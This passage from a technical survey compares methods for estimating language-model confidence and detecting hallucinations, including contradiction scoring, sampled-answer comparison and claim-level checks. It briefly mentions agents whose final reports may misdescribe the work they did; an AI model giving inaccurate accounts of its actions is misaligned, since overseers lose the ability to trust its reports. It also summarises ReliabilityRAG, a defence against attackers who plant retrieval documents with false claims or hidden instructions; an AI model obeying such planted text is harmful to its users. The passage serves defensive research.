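The internal states also did worse on the changed datasets, so part of their earlier success probably came from the same shortcuts. Seo and colleagues subtract the question's AUROC from that of the internal states and treat the remainder as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. When the domains changed, the remainder grew from 0.06 to 0.13 on ParaRel but shrank from 0.15 to 0.07 on Explain. The subtraction is only approximate, because AUROCs aren't additive. If the question and the internal states both contain information about how hard the question is, the subtraction attributes all of that information to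 the question.

A much simpler signal from LLaMA transferred better to new domains on ParaRel. The researchers told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This score had an AUROC of 0.69 in the usual test and 0.73 on new domains. It requires token probabilities, so it is unavailable with black-box access. But agreement among sampled answers also reflects the model's behaviour on the particular question, so it too may transfer better than the prompt's subject. Pedapati and colleagues expected transfer between datasets to be difficult and tested their confidence models only across language models.

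A larger predictor can extract more information from the question. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They trained one version on about 10,000 of Llama's own results and another on the results of eight language models, so the second version also had about eight times as many examples. The table shows the AUROC for Llama's answers.

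| Information given to the predictor | Trained on Llama's results | Trained on eight models' results |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone was informative, but the answer added a lot. This is expected, because a predictor that sees only the question must give the answers "France" and "Denmark" the same confidence. In Lin and colleagues' terms, it can estimate the uncertainty of a prompt but not the confidence of a particular answer. The wording of the response also helped, since the full response gave better predictions than the chosen option did.

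The improvement from training on eight models suggests that questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others. Xiao and colleagues found further support for this in another test, where they trained two large models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. Llama 3 70B reached an accuracy of 77.6% and Qwen2.5 72B reached 78.2% on the same task, and neither model had a clear advantage in predicting its own results. This casts doubt on Seo and colleagues' interpretation of their remainder, because some of what a tiny encoder misses may be general knowledge about which questions are hard, which any large model could supply.

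A confidence predictor can also rank answers well on a new dataset but be poorly calibrated there. Xiao and colleagues tested a predictor that reads full responses and was trained on MMLU. On TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.90 for both, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained predictor. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered its ECE to 0.031. It is therefore worth grading at least a small sample of the new answers to recalibrate a confidence model when applying it to new questions.

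Predictions from the question alone are weaker on some benchmarks. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 language models with four ways of encoding the question and three classifiers, giving 492 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, most pairs did about as well as guessing, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. The four encodings ranged from counts of short word sequences to OpenAI embeddings, and none was consistently best. A good embedding is therefore not enough if the questions contain few patterns that separate a model's successes from its failures.

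Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured how many questions a user could keep while holding errors below a chosen limit. The best pairs kept a fair share at a 20% limit, but the share dropped sharply at 10%. The same classifiers did worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a different collection of reasoning tasks. An earlier study, *100 instances is all you need* (2024), also found that predictions from embeddings generally got worse on unfamiliar data.

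Predicting errors from the question still has a practical advantage, because it works before the language model has run. A system can decline a question or send it to a stronger model without first generating an answer. SRC can't do this, since it needs an answer to split.

Benchmark answers can also contain shortcuts. *PARALLAX* (2026) gives the example of MedHallu, for which GPT-4 wrote pairs of responses with the reference answer in its prompt. A detector trained on the difference between the paired responses learned to detect how closely the texts agreed on the surface, not whether a model was hallucinating.

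### When other features already carry the information

Even a well-encoded prompt may add nothing to features based on sampled answers. Suppose a model is right on 80% of science questions and 40% of history questions, so the subject alone helps predict whether an answer is right. Suppose also that, in both subjects, the model is right 90% of the time when its five sampled answers agree and 20% of the time when they disagree. These figures are consistent if the answers agree on six out of seven science questions and two out of seven history questions. If the confidence model already uses agreement as a feature, adding the subject doesn't improve its predictions.

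Features of the prompt help when the model makes the same error consistently. If it gives the same false date every time it answers a certain kind of history question, agreement is misleading, and a predictor that uses the question's subject can correct for this. Consistent answers can also be labeled wrong when the answer key is incomplete, since the model may give the same correct but unlisted answer five times.

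The experiment by Pedapati and colleagues can't show whether poor encoding or overlapping information caused the result. A better test would add an embedding of the question, penalise large weights, and compare the results with and without the ten features from sampled answers. It should also test performance on subjects absent from the training data.

Such a test would also matter for SRC, because SRC tends to rise with answer length, and questions that ask for an explanation produce longer answers than questions that ask for a name. A high SRC score may therefore partly reflect the type of question. If adding SRC doesn't improve a confidence model that already uses the question's embedding, SRC may have been detecting the question type instead of contradictions.

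### Comparing the question with the answer

SRC as published splits answers and does not check prompts for contradictions. Pedapati and colleagues applied their NLI model to prompts, but only to check that altered versions kept the original meaning. An NLI model can also compare the prompt with the answer, or one part of the prompt with another.

Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested the first of these in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*. They gave a DeBERTa NLI model the question and the answer, and used one minus the contradiction probability as the score. This takes one run of the NLI model and no further calls to the language model. They compared this score with others, including two obtained by asking the language model Mistral-7B about the answer. The table shows accuracy after calibration.

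| Score | TriviaQA | HaluEval | BIG-Bench | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI between input and answer | 74.5% | 56.4% | 61.9% | 75.3% |
| Mistral judges whether the answer is correct | 74.9% | 69.4% | 64.2% | 91.8% |
| Mistral judges whether the answer contradicts itself | 68.9% | 56.2% | 54.1% | 80.0% |
| NLI between the answer and ten sampled answers | 80.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

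The NLI score between input and answer was not the best on any dataset. On TriviaQA, its accuracy was 51.0% before calibration and 74.5% after, compared with 68.9% for calling every answer right. The gain of 5.6 percentage points over that baseline may come from the calibration rather than from NLI. Valentin and colleagues calibrated the scores by grouping similar cases by embeddings of the prompt and the answer, then correcting the confidence within each group, so the corrected score also contains information about the subject and wording.

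A plain question makes no claim, so an NLI model has little to compare the answer with. The answer "Normandy is located in Denmark" does not contradict the question "In what country is Normandy located?", though it would contradict a passage in the prompt that places Normandy in France. But a long passage raises the same problem that Laban and colleagues found with whole documents. On HaluEval's summaries, which came with their source documents, the NLI score did little better than guessing. Urlana and colleagues also got weak results from comparing questions with answers.

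Mistral's judgment of self-contradiction is closer to what SRC measures, since it considers only the answer. On TriviaQA, it was no more accurate than calling every answer right. It did much better on FEVER, where the texts are short factual claims. Such claims rarely contradict themselves, so Mistral was probably judging whether they were true. Using a language model in place of an NLI classifier therefore carries the risk that a good result comes from something other than detecting contradictions.

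### Contradictions inside the prompt

A contradiction between two parts of a prompt usually means that the sources conflict. Suppose one document says that a museum opened in 1950 and another says 1960. A model that follows the first document may answer "1950" every time, without hedging. The sampled answers agree with one another and none contradicts itself, so both SRC and the features based on sampling suggest high confidence, even if the museum opened in 1960 and the answer is wrong.

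The conflict shows that at least one source is wrong, but the answer may still be right if the model followed the right source. The conflict is also the same for every answer to that prompt, so a confidence model could use it to lower its confidence in all of them, but would need other evidence to choose between "1950" and "1960". Some prompts contain conflicts on purpose, for example when a user asks which of two statements is true.

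Applying SRC's random splits directly to a prompt would work badly. Prompts contain instructions and questions, which make no claims, and worked examples, which may concern unrelated subjects. Retrieved documents are also often too long for an NLI model to process in pairs.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, avoid much of this by comparing short answers instead of documents. Their method protects systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine finds documents and a language model answers from them. An attacker may plant a document that contains false claims or hidden instructions to the model. The defence works as follows:

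1. The language model answers the question from each document separately. The program drops documents for which the model replies that it doesn't know.
2. An NLI model compares every pair of answers and records a conflict if the contradiction probability reaches 0.5.
3. The program finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not conflict. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
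4. The language model answers the question again, using only the documents in that set.

For example, suppose five documents lead to the answers "France", "France", "Denmark", "France" and "Iceland". The largest set without a conflict contains the first, second and fourth documents, so the program discards the other two. With 20 documents there are about a million possible sets, which a computer can check in milliseconds. Most of the computation goes into generating an additional answer with the language model for each document.

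The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with ten retrieved documents, one of which contained planted instructions in the two attack tests.

| Language model | Documents used | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All | 56.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Consistent set | 60.0% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | All | 58.4% | 37.4% | 9.6% |
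| Llama 3.2 3B | Consistent set | 60.2% | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | All | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Consistent set | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The defence recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attacks, and lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points when there was no attack. It made the two smaller models more accurate even without an attack, perhaps because the program also removed irrelevant documents.

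Shen and colleagues prove that the method is very likely to exclude every planted document if there are enough documents, at most a fifth of them are planted, and the NLI model is accurate enough. Let m be the number of honest documents, ε₁ the chance that the NLI model reports a conflict between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses a conflict between an honest answer and a planted one. The proof requires

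ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

for some small constants μ, below 1/2, and δ, between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718. With 16 honest documents, μ just under 1/2 and δ close to 0, the NLI model may raise false alarms on about 3% of honest pairs and miss about 16% of real conflicts. With 80 honest documents, the limit on false alarms falls to about 0.6%, because there are many more honest pairs that a false alarm could separate.

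These limits are strict. The NLI model used in the paper is about 91% accurate on ordinary test pairs and 70% accurate on deliberately difficult ones, but neither figure measures its error rate on pairs of answers. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that the defence works in practice.

The proof also assumes that planted documents lead to answers that contradict the honest ones. Shen and colleagues consider this reasonable because an attacker wants the model to give an answer it would not otherwise give, such as recommending a particular product. The assumption is less reasonable for questions with several good answers. Two honest pages may recommend different cars, and an NLI model could classify the recommendations as contradictory.

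The method could also supply a feature for a confidence model, such as the share of documents outside the consistent set. If the program discards four documents out of ten, the answer may deserve less confidence than if it discards none. Shen and colleagues tested the method only as a defence, so the value of such a feature is unknown. It would fail when most sources share an error. If seven pages copy the same wrong date and three give the right one, the program discards the three correct pages, and the model answers from pages that agree on the wrong date.

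## Contradiction between separately sampled answers

Each word a language model writes depends on the words it has already written. If an answer begins by placing Normandy in Denmark, the rest will probably fit that claim, and SRC will find no contradiction. A second answer to the same prompt starts without that sentence and may name France instead. Comparing separate answers can therefore reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in a single answer, but the model has to answer the prompt several times.

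### Checking each sentence against other answers

Manakul and colleagues built the best-known method of this kind, SelfCheckGPT-NLI. It has four steps:

1. The language model gives a main answer, and a program divides it into sentences.
2. The model answers the same prompt N more times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
3. An NLI model takes each further answer as the premise and each sentence of the main answer as the hypothesis, and returns a contradiction probability.
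4. For each sentence, the program averages these probabilities over the N further answers.

If rᵢ is a sentence of the main answer and S₁ to S_N are the further answers, the score of the sentence is

score(rᵢ) = (P(contradiction | S₁, rᵢ) + … + P(contradiction | S_N, rᵢ)) / N

For example, take the main answer "Normandy is located in Denmark. Vikings settled there in the tenth century." The model then gives three more answers. The first two place Normandy in France and mention Vikings in the tenth century. The third places Normandy in Denmark and mentions Vikings without a date. The probabilities in the table are invented.

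| Sentence of the main answer | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normandy is located in Denmark. | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Vikings settled there in the tenth century. | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The first sentence gets a high score because two of the three answers contradict it. The 0.31 is the kind of middling score the two-class formula can give when a text doesn't mention a claim. Manakul and colleagues score the whole answer by averaging the sentence scores, which gives 0.40. SRC would give this answer a score near zero, since its two sentences don't conflict with each other.

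The score also shows which sentence is doubtful, whereas a high SRC score shows only that two parts conflict. But a true sentence gets a high score too if most of the other answers are wrong.

The score is an estimate, and more samples make it more accurate. Suppose a model names France in 60% of its answers and Denmark in 40%, and the NLI model makes no mistakes. On average, 60% of the further answers contradict a "Denmark" answer and 40% contradict a "France" answer. With only five samples, the "France" answer often gets the higher contradiction score by chance. The AUROC for telling the two answers apart is 0.73 with five samples and 0.90 with 20. Manakul and colleagues found in their tests that results kept improving as they added samples, but by less each time.

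### Biographies and competition mathematics

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages about subjects from WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies. For each passage, they sampled 20 more passages. People checked the 1,908 sentences in the original passages and marked 27% as accurate, 33% as partly wrong and 40% as entirely wrong.

The main measure was AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. For false sentences, precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the method flags. AUC-PR summarises precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gets an AUC-PR roughly equal to the share of sentences that are false, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing that share. The table also gives the correlation between the methods' scores for whole passages and the human ratings.

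| Method | AUC-PR, false sentences | AUC-PR, true sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Rarest word of the sentence in the samples | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| NLI, 20 samples | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT judges support, 20 samples | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |
| NLI, Wikipedia paragraph instead of samples | 91.2 | 71.6 | 0.79 |

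The NLI method clearly beat GPT-3's token probabilities, even though it needs only black-box access. It also did nearly as well with samples as with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 made something up in almost three out of four sentences, and 32 of the 238 passages were completely made up. Such inventions tend to vary from one sample to the next. Manakul and colleagues also tried a harder task, finding the entirely wrong sentences in the other 206 passages. The NLI method had an AUC-PR of 45.2 on this task, compared with 29.7 for guessing.

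The method barely worked on difficult mathematics. *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025) tested it on 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students. GPT-4o answered each problem five times, and the researchers picked one answer at random to check. Of the checked answers, 137 were accurate, 38 partly wrong and 823 entirely wrong.

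| Dataset | False: guessing | False: NLI | True: guessing | True: NLI | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio | 73.0 | 92.5 | 27.0 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| AIME | 86.3 | 87.6 | 13.7 | 17.5 | 0.05 |

On AIME, the method's AUC-PR for false answers was 87.6, only 1.3 points above the 86.3 for guessing. That is 10% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, compared with 72% for false sentences on WikiBio.

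The NLI model seems to be at least part of the problem. When Muhammed and colleagues instead used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the other answers supported the one being checked, the AUC-PR for true answers rose to 57.0 and the correlation to 0.30. The samples therefore probably contained useful disagreement that the NLI model missed. Training on short everyday sentences does little to prepare an NLI model for long derivations, where two correct solutions may use different steps and one wrong sign can make a solution incorrect.

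The exact AIME figures may be unreliable. In two cases, the published results list different models with identical values on all three measures, to two decimal places, which suggests copying errors. The SelfCheckGPT-NLI row is not one of these duplicates.

### Comparing whole answers in both directions

SelfCheckGPT-NLI uses each further answer only as the premise. Chen and Mueller, whose method BSDetector appeared in 2024, compare whole answers and average the two directions. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe this part of BSDetector as the non-contradiction probability and include it in UQLM, a free software package for confidence estimation. For an original answer y and a further answer yⱼ, the program first calculates

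pⱼ = (P(contradiction | y, yⱼ) + P(contradiction | yⱼ, y)) / 2

With m further answers, the confidence is the average of 1 − pⱼ:

NCP = ((1 − p₁) + … + (1 − p_m)) / m

Suppose the first of three further answers contradicts the original with probability 0.90 in one direction and 0.80 in the other, so the average, p₁, is 0.85. If p₂ is 0.05 and p₃ is 0.06, the NCP is (0.15 + 0.95 + 0.94) / 3, or 0.68. A high NCP means high confidence, whereas a high SRC score is a warning.

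Comparing whole answers works even if each answer is a single word, and requires only two NLI runs per additional answer. In long answers, though, the comparison can miss one false sentence among the true ones, as SRC can when it compares long parts.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested NCP and other scores on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, with 15 further answers per question. The table shows F1 scores for identifying which answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro were correct. The first column is for the best of several scores based on sampled answers, the second for the better of two scores based on token probabilities, and the third for the better of two language models acting as judges. The last column is for a weighted average of several scores, with weights tuned on marked answers.

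| Dataset | Sampled answers | Token probabilities | Language model as judge | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (science) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| NQ-Open (facts) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA (facts) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

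NCP was the best sampling score on CSQA and GSM8K, and a score based on semantic sets was best on the other four datasets. Comparing answers did at least as well as using token probabilities on every dataset, without needing access to those probabilities. However, choosing the best score after seeing the results favours the first column, which had more candidate scores than the next two.

The F1 scores also depend on how often Gemini was right. If its accuracy is a, accepting every answer gives an F1 of 2a / (1 + a). Gemini answered 28% of the NQ-Open questions correctly, so accepting everything would score 0.44, compared with 0.57 for the best sampling method. On SVAMP, where its accuracy was 70%, accepting everything would score 0.82, so the 0.89 is only 0.07 higher. The judges were models of the same generation as Gemini 1.0 Pro, and current models would probably do better.

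Bouchard and Chauhan also report that, on NQ-Open, keeping only answers with a confidence above 0.6 raised accuracy from 28% to 63% when confidence was measured with the best sampling score.

They also tried combining the scores with logistic regression, but most of the individual scores outperformed it. Pedapati and colleagues had more success with logistic regression, but on different features and datasets. A trained combination is therefore not necessarily better than the best individual score.

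### Groups of answers with the same meaning

Semantic sets group answers that entail one another, so two unrelated answers, such as "Normandy has a long coast" and "Vikings settled in Normandy", go into different sets, just as contradictory ones do. A contradiction score treats unrelated answers much like answers that agree. If a prompt asks for any fact about Normandy, five different true answers form five sets, which wrongly suggests great uncertainty, although their contradiction scores are low. If a model invents five unrelated explanations for a historical event, the contradiction scores are again low, but the five sets correctly suggest uncertainty.

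Counting the sets ignores their sizes. Semantic entropy takes the sizes into account:

SE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each set. UQLM converts this to a confidence between 0 and 1 by dividing by the largest possible entropy, the natural logarithm of the number of answers, and subtracting the result from 1. If three of five answers are "France" and two are "Denmark", the entropy is 0.67 and the confidence is 1 − 0.67/1.61, or 0.58.

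This confidence is the same for both countries because it describes the prompt, not a particular answer. With a perfect NLI model, NCP would give "France" a confidence of 0.50, because two of the other four answers agree with it, and "Denmark" 0.25, because one does. NCP is therefore better for deciding whether to trust the answer a user has received.

### Results on newer models and other tasks

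*OpenHalDet*, a benchmark released in June 2026, tests 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using answers from four open Llama and Qwen models. GPT-4o-mini labels the answers as correct or hallucinated, and the benchmark leaves out "I don't know" answers.

Its version of SelfCheckGPT-NLI differs from the original in using five samples instead of 20, another NLI model (RoBERTa) and the three-class contradiction probability. Like the original, it averages each sentence's probabilities over the samples, but it then gives the whole answer the highest sentence score. The example with Normandy and Denmark would score 0.65 instead of 0.40.

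Like SRC, this version takes a maximum at the end, but averaging first makes it less sensitive to isolated errors. If the NLI model wrongly gives one comparison 0.90 and the same sentence scores 0.05 against the other four samples, the sentence's average is 0.22. In SRC, a single split with a score of 0.90 determines the result. Averaging doesn't help if the wording of a sentence causes the NLI model to make the same error in every comparison, and a longer answer still has more chances of a high score.

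The table shows the AUROC of this method. School mathematics combines two datasets, question answering eight and programming two.

| Task | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Summaries | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| School mathematics | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
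| University-level theorems | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Programming | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Questions in many languages | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Average of all 17 datasets | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The contrast between school problems and university-level theorems fits the weak AIME results. Solutions to school problems are short and often end in a single number, so a wrong answer may plainly conflict with the others. The method did little better than guessing on university-level theorems. Computer programs are also very different from the sentences NLI models are trained on.

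Even the results near 0.50 may be too high. None of the published AUROCs is below 0.50, although some of the many weak results should have fallen below it by chance. The benchmark applies a common rule for deciding whether a high score counts as a warning, and this rule probably reverses a score that ranks answers the wrong way round. A user without labelled answers could not make that reversal.

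Averaged over all datasets, SelfCheckGPT-NLI did better than both asking the model for its confidence (AUROC 0.58 to 0.64, depending on the model) and semantic entropy (0.58 to 0.62). Perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's words were to the model that wrote them, scored 0.65 to 0.73 and beat SelfCheckGPT-NLI on three of the four models. It requires token probabilities but no additional answers. One classifier trained on the models' internal states scored 0.73 to 0.78.

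Contradiction between samples may also be a weaker signal for larger models. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT-NLI was 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B but 0.72 for Llama 3.3 70B. Urlana and colleagues also found that their NLI-based classifier did much worse on a 70-billion-parameter Llama than on an 8-billion-parameter one. Larger models may more often repeat the same error in every sample, but neither study shows that this is the cause.

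Contradiction between samples can be a misleading signal for agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The tool calls in *OpenHalDet* test a single decision, and even there perplexity did better than SelfCheckGPT-NLI on three of the four models, with AUROCs of about 0.8. After a longer task, an agent's final message is often a report of what it did. If the agent runs twice, it may report changing three files the first time and two the second, and both reports may be true because the runs differed. Sampling the report again after the same run would avoid this false alarm, but several consistent reports could still misdescribe the work. Checking the report against a record of the agent's actions would be a more direct test.

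### Long answers made up of many claims

A February 2026 comparison by Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, examined long answers in more detail, using 500 requests for biographies and 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, each gave one main answer and ten more to every request.

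The researchers compared dividing the main answer into sentences with dividing it into short claims. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted about five claims per sentence. For example, a sentence describing Katherine Ryan as "a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer" contains five claims. The same model labelled the sentences and claims by comparing them with Wikipedia articles.

An NLI model then compared each sentence or claim with every further answer. Bouchard and colleagues tried three scores: the entailment probability, one minus the contradiction probability, and a two-class version of entailment that leaves out neutral. For claims, the entailment probability had the highest AUROC for all five language models on both datasets, ranging from 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies and from 0.67 to 0.72 on the other facts. The best AUROCs for sentences were lower, at 0.65 to 0.72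 on biographies and 0.57 to 0.67 on the other facts.

Entailment probably does better because other answers often omit an invented detail instead of contradicting it. If an answer falsely claims that a politician once worked as a beekeeper, ten other sampled biographies may not mention beekeeping. The contradiction probability is then low, as it is for a true claim, but the entailment probability is also low, which correctly marks the claim as doubtful.

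To score whole answers, the researchers averaged the scores of their parts and measured how well this average correlated with the share of parts that were true. The table shows the results for biographies. The last column gives the results of comparing whole answers without dividing them into parts.

| Language model | Claims, entailment | Claims, non-contradiction | Sentences, non-contradiction | Whole answers, non-contradiction |
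|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Dividing the answers into claims helped the contradiction score for every model, but switching to entailment helped more. On the second dataset, however, non-contradiction was among the best ways to score whole answers, and non-contradiction between undivided answers was the best method for GPT-4o-mini.

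Bouchard and colleagues also tried scoring an answer by its least certain part, which corresponds to the maximum in SRC. This lowered the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. However, the test favoured averaging because the target was also an average. An answer with one false claim out of 25 is 96% true by this target, but would count as wrong under a measure that allows no false claims. The researchers accept that scoring by the minimum may be preferable when a single unsupported claim could do serious harm.

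A program can also use scores for individual claims to edit an answer, discarding the least certain claims and having a language model rewrite the answer from the rest. When the researchers discarded half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims about people, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. The edited answer is shorter, however, and a reader may trust it more than the remaining errors justify.

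More complicated methods brought little benefit. One collected the claims from all the answers and built a network linking each claim to the answers that entailed it. Its AUROC was higher than that of plain entailment in eight of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.01.

Another method turned each claim into a question and checked whether the language model answered it consistently. This did much worse, partly because many claims do not suit such questions. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, the question might be what her profession was, and "comedian" and "singer" would count as inconsistent answers although both are true.

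### What sampling and splitting require

The table counts the extra work for a main answer of ten sentences. The sampling methods use five more answers of the same length, and the claim-based methods are assumed to use 50 claims. The counts for claims and matched sentences follow the formulas by Bouchard and colleagues.

| Method | Further language model calls | NLI runs |
|---|---|---|
| SRC, five splits, one direction | 0 | 5 |
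| SRC, five splits, both directions | 0 | 10 |
| Non-contradiction probability | 5 | 10 |
| Semantic sets, six answers | 5 | up to 30 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 5 | 50 |
| Each sentence against each sentence of the other answers | 5 | 500 |
| Each claim against the other answers | 6 | 250 |
| Network of claims | 16 | up to about 750 |
| One question per claim, five further answers to each | 351 | 250 |

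SelfCheckGPT-NLI needs 50 NLI runs because it compares ten sentences with five answers. Semantic sets need up to 30 because six answers form 15 pairs, and each pair is compared in both directions. The claim-based method uses its sixth call to divide the main answer into claims. The figure for the network assumes that all the answers together contain three times as many different claims as the main answer. That was the average with ten samples and is probably too high with five.

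The calls to the language model usually take far longer than the NLI runs. *OpenHalDet* timed its methods on short answers by Llama 3.2 3B, averaging about 45 tokens per sample. SelfCheckGPT-NLI took 441 seconds for 100 answers, including about 5 seconds for the NLI step. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds and had almost the same AUROC on these datasets, 0.77. Generating the samples in parallel can shorten the wait, but it doesn't remove the cost of the extra tokens.

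Taking fewer samples reduces the computation in proportion. Bouchard and colleagues found negligible gains beyond five samples when comparing sentences or claims with further answers. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for "France" and "Denmark", which concerned two answers to the same prompt. Most tests mix many prompts, and a few samples may be enough to tell a prompt on which the model is nearly certain from one on which it is guessing.

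SRC needs an answer of at least two sentences, while the sampling methods can compare one-word answers. But SRC works on a stored answer even when the prompt is lost or the language model is no longer available. The sampling methods need both the prompt and the model, and they need the model's answers to vary.

Sampling detects claims that change when the model answers again, which is common when it guesses a name or a date. SRC instead detects claims that conflict within one answer, such as a total that doesn't match the figures listed earlier. If every sample repeats the same mismatch, the other answers support each sentence, so comparing answers may miss an error that SRC could find.

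For a program that already samples five answers, adding SRC to SelfCheckGPT-NLI would raise the number of NLI runs from 50 to 55 and require no extra language model calls. Using SRC first, to decide which answers need sampling, would save little computation. If it flags 10 answers out of 100, the program can skip sampling for those 10, but the other 90 still need the full check because a low SRC score is weak evidence that an answer is right.

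## False answers that contain no contradiction

The main objection to SRC is that most false answers may be consistent, because a language model tends to write later text that agrees with its earlier mistakes.

In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) had the language model Llama 3.3 70B describe Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. One of its answers began by calling him an Irish architect, then gave him a birthplace in Dublin, a firm called Baxter Byrne Associates, a building called Arkangel Tower and two architecture awards. All 11 claims in the answer were false, but they fit together well. A text that has just introduced an architect is much more likely to go on to mention a tower than a racing car.

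SRC would probably give this answer a low score. Comparing separate answers would help only partly, because three of the model's five answers described Byrne as an architect and so supported one another.

Fan and colleagues write that long answers are "rarely self-contradictory" for this reason. They expect this because of how language models work, but they did not count contradictions.

### Asking about each claim separately

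Their method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (IUQ), tests whether a model gives the same information when the rest of its answer is out of sight:

1. The language model answers the prompt five times.
2. The same model breaks each answer into short claims.
3. For each claim, it writes up to three questions that the claim answers, such as "What is Rory Byrne's profession?"
4. It answers each question three times, without the original answer in front of it.
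5. It estimates how strongly the new answers contradict the claim and the claims before it, from 0 to 1.

The faithfulness of a claim, F, is 1 minus its average contradiction score. The model answered the question about Byrne's profession with "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. The contradiction scores were 0.5, 1 and 1, so the claim that he is an Irish architect has a faithfulness of 0.17.

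The judge in the last step is a language model, not an NLI model. Its first score looks like a mistake, since "He is an architect" doesn't contradict the claim, but correcting that score to 0 would raise the faithfulness only to 0.33. "Civil engineer" is also wrong, so the new answers show that the model is uncertain but don't include the correct answer.

Faithfulness can miss invented details. For example, one answer included the claim that Byrne had won a President's Award of Excellence in Architecture. When asked which award he had received, the model output two different ones. A person can win several awards, so the contradiction scores were low and the faithfulness was 0.72. But only one of the five original answers supported the claim. IUQ therefore combines faithfulness with support, S, the share of the original answers that entail the claim.

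It also passes some of the suspicion about one claim on to the claims after it:

W(cᵢ) = (1 − F(cᵢ)) + (1 − F(cᵢ₋₁))e^(−λ) + (1 − F(cᵢ₋₂))e^(−2λ) + …

where λ sets how quickly the effect fades. The second claim about Byrne, that he pioneered green building, has a faithfulness of 0.40. If λ is 1, its weight is 0.60 + 0.83 × 0.37, or 0.91, and a third of that comes from the false claim that he is an architect.

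The published formula for a claim's uncertainty is S × W. Taken literally, this would make a claim more uncertain when more answers supported it, so S probably stands for a lack of support.

Fan and colleagues tested IUQ on six language models, using 50 biographies from the FActScore dataset and 50 LongFact prompts on other subjects. GPT-4o marked each claim as correct or incorrect by comparing it with Wikipedia. The table shows the average AUROC over the six models.

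| Score | FActScore | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the new answers | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Support from the original answers | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| IUQ, comparing with later claims | 0.846 | 0.731 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

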